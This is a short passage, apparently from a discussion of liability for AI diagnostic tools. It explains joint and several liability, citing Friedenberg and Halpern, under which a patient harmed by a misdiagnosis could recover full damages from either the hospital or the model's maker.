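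The doctor's failure in this duty need not reduce the maker's responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern describe joint and several liability, which courts apply in some cases where several parties caused the same injury. Under this rule, a patient harmed by a confirmed misdiagnosis could recover full damages from either the hospital or the model's maker, and the two would then have to settle how to divide them.
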